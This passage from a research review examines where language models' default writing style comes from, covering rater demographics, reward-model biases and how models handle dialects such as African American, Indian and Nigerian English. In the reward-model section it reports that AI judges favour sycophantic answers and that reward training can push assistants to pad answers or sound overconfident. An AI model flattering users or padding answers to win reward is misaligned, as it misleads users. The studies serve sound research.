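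Even these gaps may be partly accidental. The analysis accounts for differences between emails but not for each person having rated about 50 of them, so a few unusually generous people can raise a whole group's average. This may explain the uneven results by age. Compared with the youngest raters, people aged 25–29 gave ratings 0.29 points higher, but people aged 30–34 gave ratings only 0.08 points higher. Ideas of politeness seem unlikely to change that much at 25 and mostly change back at 30.

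All of these raters lived in one country, and differences between countries could be larger. The nearest evidence is about behaviour, not style. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected judgments from 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, about how someone should act in various situations, and found similar answers across nationalities, ages and genders. But those two countries have fairly similar norms of behaviour, so the study provides little evidence about Kenya or the Philippines.

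In the rewriting task, 257 Americans tried to make emails more polite. Their versions had 26% more words and 36% more sentences, and scored 88% more formal, 25% more positive and slightly less certain on automatic measures. A model that makes a letter longer and more formal when a user asks only for politeness is making the same changes these participants made.

### Whose ratings do models resemble?

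Researchers can also have models rate the same emails and check which people they agree with. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude this way, without telling them whom to imitate. Both models' ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black raters, by 0.14 to 0.15 points. Age, gender and occupation made no significant difference for politeness.

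The racial gap may simply reflect how generously each group rated. Black raters in this dataset gave ratings about 0.13 points higher than White raters did, so any strict judge will be further from them by roughly that amount, whatever it learned from. The largest gaps were by education. The models were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from people who had not finished high school than from everyone else, but that group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings in the analysis, probably from three or four people. Schäfer and colleagues emphasize that the effects are small, that demographics explain little of the variation, and that neither model has a clear default persona.

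Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a similar conclusion with three other models and four sets of ratings, including the politeness data. A model was at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than with another. The favoured group also varied between datasets, as the models agreed more with White raters about politeness and offensiveness but more with non-White raters in one set of judgments about toxic comments. Disagreement among raters about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than the raters' demographics did.

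These results make it less likely that models have simply absorbed one group's sense of style. But a model could rate politeness much as most Americans do and still write letters that few of them would write.

### What would settle the question?

An experiment would need to vary the raters' backgrounds and their task separately. Researchers could show the same pairs of texts, one more elaborate than the other, to people of similar age and education in, say, Nigeria, the Philippines, Britain and the United States. Half of each group would work quickly on unfamiliar subjects, as paid raters often do, and half would have plenty of time and know the subject. If background is the cause, the countries should differ even on the same task. If the task is the cause, the hurried raters in all four countries should favour the elaborate version, and that preference should fade among the others.

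Finding enough suitable people should be possible. *Pushback in a Haystack*, a study of how models respond to factual errors, notes that many workers on Prolific, the recruitment website that Juzek and Ward used, already have experience of rating AI output (*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) treats this as a drawback, because it wanted ordinary users). The number of ratings is a bigger obstacle. Suppose one country's raters choose the wordier text 52.4% of the time and another's choose it 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need this many ratings from each country:

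2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.024² ≈ 6,800

That is more than Juzek and Ward had in total, and the true requirement is higher because each person gives many ratings.

Researchers could answer part of the question more cheaply with existing preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the available datasets typically record only the prompt, the answers and the choice, so most of them can't show how preferences differ by country. PRISM and Community Alignment are exceptions, because they include raters from several countries and record information about them. Researchers could use these two to check whether people in different countries favour longer words or fewer contractions when they compare the same answers. They would have to separate style from content, since an Indian and an Italian rater may choose different answers because they disagree about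 the subject.

Differences between raters would still not prove that the model's default came from them. Proving that would require training two copies of the same model, one on each group's choices, with the same prompts and the same amount of data. If both copies wrote the tenant's formal letter in the same style, the raters' background could not have shaped it. The cause would have to be something the copies shared, such as the rating task, the pretraining text or the way a reward model turns choices into scores.

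## Do reward models add preferences that people do not hold?

Preference data record which answer the raters chose but usually not why, so a reward model can learn to favour a trait that the raters didn't care about or even disliked. The assistant's default style would then include a trait that no group of raters wanted.

### How choices become scores

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number. To connect these numbers to choices, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores:

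Probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have the same score, each should win half the time. If A's score is 1 point higher, A should win 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points raises this to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt matters, so adding 10 points to both would change nothing.

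An invented example shows how length can earn a score of its own. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs, each with a long and a short answer, and always choose the more accurate one. They don't care about length. But writers who check their facts also tend to write more, so the long answer is the accurate one in 65 pairs. A reward model that can't check facts fits these choices best if it scores long answers higher by:

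ln(65 ÷ 35) = 0.62

Now suppose the assistant can give the same facts in 100 words or pad them out to 200. Raters who cared only about accuracy would have no preference, but the padded version still gets 0.62 points more. If the assistant padded half of its answers before training and β is 5, the formula from Dierking and colleagues gives:

Odds of padding after training = 1 × e^(5 × 0.62) ≈ 22 to 1

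The assistant now pads about 96% of its answers. A real reward model can detect some errors, so it would probably reward length less than this one does. But it still rewards length somewhat, as long as length helps it predict choices that it can't predict from other features.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that people tended to pick the more verbose answer in all three collections of human votes it compared. People may like length itself, or longer answers may more often contain what they need.

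### Changing one trait at a time

To separate these possibilities, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in only one trait. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing too readily. In their jargon example, a plain statement that exercise helps with body weight becomes a claim that it "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".

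GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to add the trait, and then rewrote the result to remove the trait again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Any rewrite also changes a text in other ways, as van Nuenen's experiment showed, but with this method most of those changes appear in both texts.

Each trait had 100 questions. Four reward models, all trained on a public preference dataset called Skywork, scored both versions. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote. Most of the judges were online workers in the United States and Britain, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions were about their own field.

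| Trait added | Reward models chose the altered answer | People chose the altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Sycophancy | less often than people | about 50% |

The result for structure suggests that reward models learned a human preference for lists. (The appendix gives the same prompt for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that prompt, the pairs didn't isolate structure.) For length, reward models and people tended to have opposite preferences. For jargon, the reward models were nearly indifferent, whereas people rejected it about four times out of five. Training an assistant on these scores would therefore do little to encourage or discourage jargon.

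Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose between the answers. These judges picked the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore add a preference for flattery that these reward models didn't have.

The percentages for people are fairly reliable. For length, 89 pairs remained after the researchers dropped ties and split votes, which puts the true human figure between about 24% and 44%. The majority votes on individual pairs are much less reliable. The published agreement rate implies that all three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs, or 16%, while three coin flips would agree 25% of the time. This comparison is rough because people could also vote for a tie. The unreliable votes affect the paper's main measure, the share of pairs on which a reward model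 contradicts the human majority. That share averaged 39.4% across the five traits, but some of it must be noise in the votes.

The jargon result also depends on who judged the text. The prompt for adding jargon asked for text that would suit "a technically proficient audience", but the judges were members of the public, and specialists might have chosen differently.

Testing reward models on answers that nobody altered would be a useful check. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. In each pair, people chose the shorter answer, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that has learned to value length for its own sake should do badly on these pairs.

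### Where the extra preferences come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Yet when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the one with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Jargon probably did better in the Skywork data because it often comes with expertise in ordinary answers, just as length came with accuracy in the invented example.

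In the altered pairs, the average correlation between having more of a trait and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't train a reward model from scratch on data without the imbalance.

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so some of its preferences may come from pretraining rather than from human ratings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions about the best, greatest or worst thing. More common words tended to get higher scores, in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". When the analysis accounted for how positive each word was, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". This is uneven evidence that reward models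 favour common words, which raters were not asked to reward.

Reward models may also have learned to favor the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores from five reward models with how typical each answer was of each of ten language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. Preference data often contain answers from well-known models, so a reward model could learn to recognize their phrasing. The correlations don't show how much of this is due to style, because one model's answers may also be better than another's.

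### Removing one preference can create another

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. Between 500 and 1,000 such examples per trait reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

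| Trait | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The method always puts the trait in the worse answer, so it trains the model to penalize the trait in general. That helps with jargon, which people mostly rejected, but not with lists, which they liked.

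Developers of newer reward models seem to have overcorrected for length in a similar way. Fein and colleagues gave their five reward models school maths problems with a wrong answer and a right one, and varied the length of the right one. An older model was more likely to choose correctly when the right answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose correctly when the right answer was wordy. These newer models prefer brevity, a preference that raters probably don't hold either.

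Correcting the scores may also change the assistant in ways that a test of the reward model can't detect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The reward model still gave higher scores to confident answers, so the Llama model could score well by expressing confidence when length no longer helped.

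Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections to reward models and found that none had enough evidence to show that it removed one preference without creating another. To show this, researchers have to train an assistant on the corrected scores, or at least use them to select its answers, and then measure several traits of those answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their corrected reward models only on existing answers, so the effect of their method on an assistant's writing is unknown.

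### African American English

A reward model could also favour one language variety over another. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They started with 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer in mainstream American English. A program translated the prompts and answers into African American English using rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

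After translation, the 17 reward models identified the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a number when the prompt was in mainstream English ("What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"), but scored the number higher when the prompt was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

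Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the same text in African American English and mainstream English. They used the translated answers and 2,365 pairs written by people. Most of these pairs consist of a tweet in African American English and a mainstream version that someone wrote later. In the table, a positive effect means that mainstream English scored higher, and effects are measured in units of the scores' typical spread.

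| | Machine-translated answers | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Range of effects | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Average effect | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Reward models that favoured mainstream English | 17 | 6 |
| Reward models that favoured African American English | 0 | 9 |
| No clear difference | 0 | 2 |

One reward model, SOLAR, had a value of 0.47 on the translations but −0.65 on the human-written pairs. If the reward models simply scored African American English lower, each model's two values should have the same sign.

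Flaws in the translations may explain much of the difference. Linguistics students who speak African American English rated the pronunciation-based method 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer offers to review a user's blood test and asks them to "uploat" the results. A reward model may score this answer lower because the word looks like a typing error. The translation rules also put casual spellings into the careful prose of an AI assistant, a mixture that few speakers of any variety would write. These flaws could also explain the fall in accuracy, since they make the text harder to judge.

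The human-written pairs have weaknesses too. The reward models scored each text without a prompt, and a tweet is unlike an assistant's answer. The direction of translation is also reversed, since the mainstream version is the rewrite in these pairs. Reward models that preferred originals to rewrites, whatever the variety, would produce roughly the pattern in the table. A fairer test would have speakers of African American English answer the same prompts in both varieties, and Mire and colleagues call for this kind of data.

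This problem affects their test of whether reward models favour answers in the user's own variety less, because the same two answers follow both versions of the prompt. Any awkwardness in the translated answer counts against it equally in both cases. The mainstream answer had an average advantage of 0.62 with a mainstream prompt and 0.57 with a prompt in African American English, where all 17 reward models still favoured it. The user's variety made almost no difference, so training on these scores would teach an assistant to reply in mainstream English to everyone.

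Some users may share a reward model's preference for mainstream answers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their variety as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. But a reward model that ignores how the user writes can't serve users who feel differently.

Newer reward models don't uniformly penalize African American English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten of them reasoning problems in African American English and mainstream English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight scored the answer differently depending on the variety. Pooled scores were higher for algorithm problems written in mainstream English, but higher for logic and planning problems written in African American English. All the effects were small, at most 0.25.

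This result is weak evidence of what an assistant would learn, because only the question changed. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a few points to every answer to one version of a question has no effect. Yang also found that words and word fragments that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than those that appeared only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". But the reward models scored them as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models would score a letter.

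### What this could do to "plain" and "professional"

A reward model's preferences matter most when the request leaves the style open. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write answers to questions about people's values and then rewrite them in 16 styles. Two reward models and four general-purpose models chose between the answers. Without any information about the user, the models mostly favoured longer, colder and harder-to-read answers, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. The researchers suggest this is because a "professional/formal" register dominates post-training examples, but they didn't test this.

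Almost all of these preferences conflict with a request for "plain" writing. The reward model's input includes the request, so it can reward an answer for being plain. But many answers would count as plain, and among those it may still give higher scores to the longer and more difficult ones. The newer reward models that penalize wordiness could cause the opposite problem. The summary of the breath test that readers liked used extra words to explain its medical term, and a penalty on length would discourage such explanations.

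Many of the features these reward models favour are also part of a "professional" style. An assistant trained on their scores might therefore change little when told to be professional, because its default style is already close. It might also keep jargon that members of the public would reject, since the reward models in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues hardly penalized it.

When told a user's preferences, the models can mostly apply them. The best ones in the study by Ghate and colleagues chose correctly more than 99% of the time when they received only the relevant preferences. This figure overstates their accuracy, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes under the same conditions. With a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, accuracy stayed below 75%. A short, specific instruction may therefore work better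 than a long description of the user.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a reward for one style changed the default. It traces the models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. The reward designed to encourage this personality scored answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

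The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instruction. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in these answers as in answers with the instruction, although the reward applied only to answers with it. OpenAI also found many such mentions among the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, a later model that never had the Nerdy option. The company doesn't say whether human ratings played any part in this reward, so the case can't show that a reward model departed from its raters' preferences. It does show that a reward for a loosely defined style can favour words that nobody meant to encourage, and that these words can reach users who never asked for the style. People noticed the goblins because they were odd, but if a reward for "professional" writing favoured "regarding" over "about", few users would find it strange enough to report.

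## Whose writing do the results resemble, and what happens to other varieties?

A model's habits could come from its training text, its raters or its reward model, and the evidence doesn't show which. Researchers can still compare the finished text with the writing of different groups to see whose it resembles. Sourati and colleagues did this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, the paper with the chair passage, and also measured whether rewriting makes different authors sound more alike.

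### Do rewritten texts vary less?

Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all older than ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them. Four of their twelve instructions asked for natural, plain, formal or academic prose. Seven asked for better grammar, clarity, readability, fluency, transitions, conciseness or general polish, and one was "Rephrase the following text".

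The researchers gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures. Four concern vocabulary, such as the share of different words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then compared how much the scores varied from text to text before and after rewriting.

They report that rewriting reduced this variance by 21 to 50%. The results are slightly less uniform in the paper's main table, which covers two of the instructions (correcting grammar and rephrasing). Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve comparisons, by 18 to 50%. When Gemini rephrased Reddit stories, the fall was small enough to be chance, and when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23%. The meaning of the texts hardly changed, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

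Longer texts repeat more words, so the vocabulary measures depend partly on length. Their variance could fall without any change in style if the models made the texts more equal in length. But van Nuenen used many other measures and found a similar narrowing in a newer model, so the effect is probably real.

Sourati and colleagues also tracked about 778,000 stories, local news articles and abstracts published since 2018. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variance fell faster than before in the stories and abstracts, and it began to fall in the news articles, where it had been rising slightly. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because other things changed over the same years. Abstracts were already becoming more alike before 2022. In the news articles, much of the drop came right at the release, before many reporters could have started using ChatGPT, and AI use did not predict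 later changes in variance. AI use did predict later changes in the Reddit stories, but only after a 20-month delay, and the data end 24 months after the release.

### Older, male and Democratic

To find out whose style the rewrites moved towards, Sourati and colleagues trained programs on the original texts to predict an author's traits, then had them predict the traits again from the rewritten texts. For age, gender and political party, they used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress. For the other traits, they used student essays, short responses to news stories and Facebook posts by people who had filled in questionnaires. A perfect score in the table would be 1.

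| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

The programs lost about 85% of their advantage over guessing when predicting an author's age, and 36% when predicting gender. Rewriting therefore hides some, but far from all, of what a text reveals about its author.

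Rewriting reduced some differences between writers much more than others. In the original speeches, women used more words for negative emotions than men did, and this difference shrank by almost two-thirds in the rewrites. Students who were more neurotic also used more of these words than other students, but that difference stayed about the same. Some of the links that the paper counts as lost hardly changed. For example, the correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends fell only from 0.075 to 0.060.

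The programs' new mistakes were also skewed. Among the speeches they had classified correctly at first, they changed their guess from younger to older, from Republican to Democrat, and from female to male more often than the reverse. The shifts for age and party were large, and the one for gender was small. In the other collections, rewriting made authors look less empathetic, less extraverted and more concerned with morality.

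"Older, male and Democratic" here means similar to the speeches of older, male and Democratic members of Congress, who don't talk like most older men or most Democrats. The speeches date from the 1870s to the 2010s. Women have served in large numbers only in recent decades, so a program could have learned to associate old-fashioned language with men. It might then have classified a rewrite as male merely because it sounded more formal and dated. The researchers balanced their sample by gender, party and age, but they don't describe balancing it by period.

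The guesses are also hard to interpret because the programs were not trained on rewritten text, and a program may favour one answer for any unfamiliar text. The classifier that Utami and Sasano trained on research abstracts overused the label "Korean" for GPT-4o's rewrites, but this is little evidence that GPT-4o learned its English from Koreans. Researchers could have human editors revise the same speeches to test whether any careful revision moves the guesses in the same directions.

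Even a flawless program could show only whose writing a text resembles, not where its style came from. GPT-3.5's rewrites looked like the work of older people, yet about three-quarters of the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, a closely related model, were under 35. A senator may avoid contractions because of his schooling and the customs of the chamber, while a model may avoid them because its training rewarded polished answers. The two texts would look alike although neither influenced the other. The result is therefore compatible with all three explanations of where the default comes from.

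The models that did the rewriting are also old, and current ones could shift the guesses less or in other directions.

### "Kindly do the needful"

In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) studied language varieties rather than age, gender or party. They looked for 108 words, phrases and constructions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English in emails, social media posts and news articles, had five small open models rewrite the texts, and counted how many of these expressions survived. In their opening example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

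When told to make a text "more professional & grammatically correct", the models removed 53.1% of the expressions. They removed 71.5% of those expressing politeness or respect, such as "Respected sir", 56.3% of grammatical constructions such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary such as "do the needful". The paper's headline figure is much lower, at 10.26%, apparently because it averages over many texts that contained no such expressions.

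The average loss per text was 19% lower when the researchers replaced an instruction containing the word "professional" with one that asked only for better clarity and grammar. The reduction grew to 29% when they also asked the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions", so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the first change.

The researchers didn't have speakers of these varieties judge the results. Some of the emails came from American archives, including Enron's, so a "kindly" in the data may not come from an Indian writer. Users may also want some of the removals. "Discuss about" is a mistake in standard American English, but Navneet and colleagues treat it as a feature of a legitimate variety. An instruction to make a text "grammatically correct" doesn't specify which grammar, so the models had to choose, as they do with "formal".

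### African American English as the unexpected choice

Over 30 million people speak African American English (AAE), which has its own consistent grammar. In "he be working", for example, "be" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. Reward models sometimes score AAE lower than mainstream English, though the evidence is mixed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested what six medium-sized and large open models predict will come next when a text begins in AAE.

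The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate tweets in AAE into standard American English, which gave them 17,479 usable pairs. They split each version into a beginning and a continuation. For all six models, the standard continuation was more predictable than the AAE one, even after an AAE beginning. The difference was largest in tweets with certain sentence structures, especially negative concord, where several negative words express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody".

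This comparison is flawed because people wrote the AAE continuations but Gemini wrote the standard ones, and machine-written text tends to be easy for language models to predict. (The detector that Sourati and colleagues used to identify AI text relies on this.) Some of the apparent preference for standard English could therefore be a preference for Gemini's prose. The researchers also had Gemini translate the standard versions back into AAE to check the translations. Using those back-translations as the AAE continuations would have been a fairer test.

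The researchers also asked the models directly which continuation was better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation after an AAE beginning 40.1% of the time. Gemma 3 seemed to be an exception at 63.4%, but it chose AAE 42.9% of the time in a later part of the study, which used 2,000 pairs from the same collection. The gap between Gemma's two results is far too large to be chance, so it may not be an exception.

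None of the models was editing anyone's text, so "correct" in the paper's title is a little strong. The result matters most for tools that finish people's sentences, where someone who accepts a few suggestions in a row could end up with a message that switches partway through from their own variety to another.

The researchers could shift this preference by steering the models' internal activity, as Kialy and colleagues did with slang. Three native speakers from the research team compared continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which came from the adjusted models. They judged the adjusted version the better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the ordinary one in 9.8%. They also flagged 35.2% of the ordinary continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5.1% of the adjusted ones. A model can therefore lean towards standard English and still exaggerate AAE when it uses it.

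### What happens when someone asks for the dialect

In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three small or older models write tweets in AAE and compared them with real tweets and interviews by counting seven grammatical features. For five of those features, the table shows how many sentences per 10,000 contained each one.

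| Feature | Example | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ain't" | "I ain't doing all that." | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord | "I don't never have no problems." | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Habitual "be" | "He be doing too much." | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| "done" for a completed action | "I done lost my wallet." | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |
| "is" or "are" left out | "Your mama a weight-lifter." | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |

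Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did, but habitual "be" only about a tenth as often. Outsiders probably know "ain't" best, whereas using habitual "be" correctly requires knowing what it means. GPT-4o mini used "ain't" half as often as people did and habitual "be" twice as often. Both models left out "is" and "are" about as often as people did overall, but apparently never after "he" or "she", where people often do.

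The human-written tweets are from 2013, so some of the differences could reflect changes in how people tweet. The collection also identifies likely AAE without confirming that each author speaks it.

For the interviews, the models had to speak as an African American man or woman from a particular city and tell their life story. GPT-4o mini used negative concord in 23 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with 515 in real interviews. Dunlap and McCoy treat this as underuse, but the instructions they print for the interviews never mention the dialect, and a Black American speaking to a stranger might well choose standard English. The content is more worrying. Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews from each model and found many absent fathers, neighbourhoods full of gangs, and escapes through basketball or the army, none of which was in the instructions.

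Models can also caricature a dialect through spelling. In *Vernacular?*, Aich, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked five models to give opinions in African American English (AAE) on subjects such as policing. The models wrote "dey" for "they" and "aight" for "alright", and they still used stereotyped language when the researchers supplied transcripts of real speakers that contained none. Spellings like "dey" only imitate an accent, so a text can be full of them without using any AAE grammar.

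In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) had 228 Black Americans judge AAE written by models. When the models were given suitable prompts and examples, the judges found their writing about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech. Asking for the dialect therefore doesn't inevitably produce the stereotypes, though most users won't have good examples at hand.

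A similar mistake occurs with Nigerian English. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT rewrote an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which Nigerian academics would not normally use in an abstract. ChatGPT treated the request for Nigerian English as a request for casual language, although Nigerian English has its own formal writing.

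### The argument about standard language ideology

"Standard language ideology" is linguists' term for the belief that one variety of a language is inherently better or more correct than the others. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) argue that AI models spread this belief. If a model writes standard American English to everyone and presents it as "correct" or "professional", users may conclude that other varieties are incorrect or unprofessional.

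Many linguists hold that all varieties of a language are equally capable of expressing ideas, and that a standard variety owes its prestige to the power of the people associated with it. Those people's language also dominates the training data. English makes up an estimated 60% of online content, although only 17% of people speak it, and the filters developers use to clean web pages remove a disproportionate amount of non-standard English. If a model interprets standard English most accurately, users have a reason to switch to that variety, which makes the others even rarer in the text developers collect.

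Smith and colleagues rely partly on a 2024 study of how ChatGPT replied to people writing in ten varieties of English. Its replies to messages in the eight non-standard varieties contained at least 84% fewer of the variety's features than the messages did. For African American, Jamaican, Scottish and Singaporean English, the reduction was over 96%. Native speakers also found the replies to non-standard varieties more demeaning and condescending than those to standard ones.

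The condescension in the replies is stronger evidence of harm than their use of standard English, because nobody wants a condescending reply in any variety. A reply in standard English doesn't change the user's own words, and someone who writes to a bank in Scots may not expect an answer in Scots.

The rest of the argument is more speculative. Smith and colleagues distinguish the behavior researchers have observed in models from its possible effects on society. They infer those effects partly from research on schools, where pressure to use standard English can affect how Black students see themselves. A chatbot might have a similar effect, but the 2024 study measured ChatGPT's replies and didn't test whether reading them made people think less of their own variety.

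Ugwuanyi traces the same belief through several stages of a model's development, including the instructions that companies give to data workers. He cites a study of workers in Kenya, Nigeria, India and other countries who felt that strict quality rules, based on Western norms, pushed out their own ways of using English. This complicates the theory that raters pass on their own dialect, because a rater in Lagos who follows such rules could teach a model Western English instead.

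He also reports that in a large collection of online news, "delve into" stayed at about 1.5 uses per million words from 2018 to 2022 and then rose to 4.68 in 2023. The phrase was most common in Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top countries. This counts against the suggestion that ChatGPT learned the word from Nigerian raters, and the collection is much larger than the ones Juzek and Ward searched. But the collection contains news articles, and the word was supposed to be common in Nigerian business letters.

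The belief about Nigeria has had consequences anyway. In 2024, the investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it, and more than 17 million people saw the post. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. Marcus Olang, the Kenyan writer whose proposal sounded too much like ChatGPT, made a similar complaint. The Nigerians' replies also show how much the answer depends on what the results are compared with. Sourati and colleagues compared rewrites with speeches in Congress and found that they resembled those of older Democrats. A reader in Lagos may compare the same kind of prose with a school essay and find it familiar.

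American English dominates among the varieties that count as standard. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), a discussion among scholars of World Englishes, one participant says that "only one dominant English remains" in formal use, the American standard. The spelling counts by Nayeem and Rafiei support a weaker claim, since asking for British English did reduce the share of answers with American spelling.

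The scholars also see some benefits. Listing Indian English as an option in a writing tool gives it some recognition, and even a clumsy imitation of Nigerian English makes that variety a little more visible. Ugwuanyi borrows the term "standardisation paradox" from the linguist Christian Mair for the possibility that AI makes English both more uniform and more varied. Models favour standard English, but they also learn from text by people all over the world, and developers can add small components that adapt a model to a particular dialect.

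### The case for a standard default

A shared standard helps people who speak different local varieties understand each other. "Prepone" is a useful Indian English word for moving a meeting to an earlier time, but a colleague in Leeds may not know it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of a standard have long pointed to mutual understanding, easier administration and access to education, but reply that these benefits have never been evenly distributed. People who grew up speaking something close to the standard get them without extra effort, while others have to learn a new way of writing and may hear that their old one is wrong.

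That unfairness is also one reason people ask for the standard. Employers and schools often reward it, so a job applicant who asks a model for "professional" English may want the changes that Navneet and colleagues count as losses. A model that kept "kindly do the needful" in an application to an American firm might preserve the applicant's voice but lose them the interview. The applicant didn't create the firm's preference and can't change it by writing differently.

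An assistant that adopts the user's dialect can also offend. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with 498 speakers of AAE and 487 speakers of queer slang, the vocabulary associated with LGBTQ+ communities. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of someone's watch. For each question, they could accept an assistant's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. One assistant used standard English and the other used the participant's variety. GPT-4 wrote the phrases in advance, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five reviewers recognized as the intended variety.

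The results below come from the roughly 400 people in each group who noticed which variety the assistant was using.

| | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted more suggestions from | the standard assistant | no clear difference |
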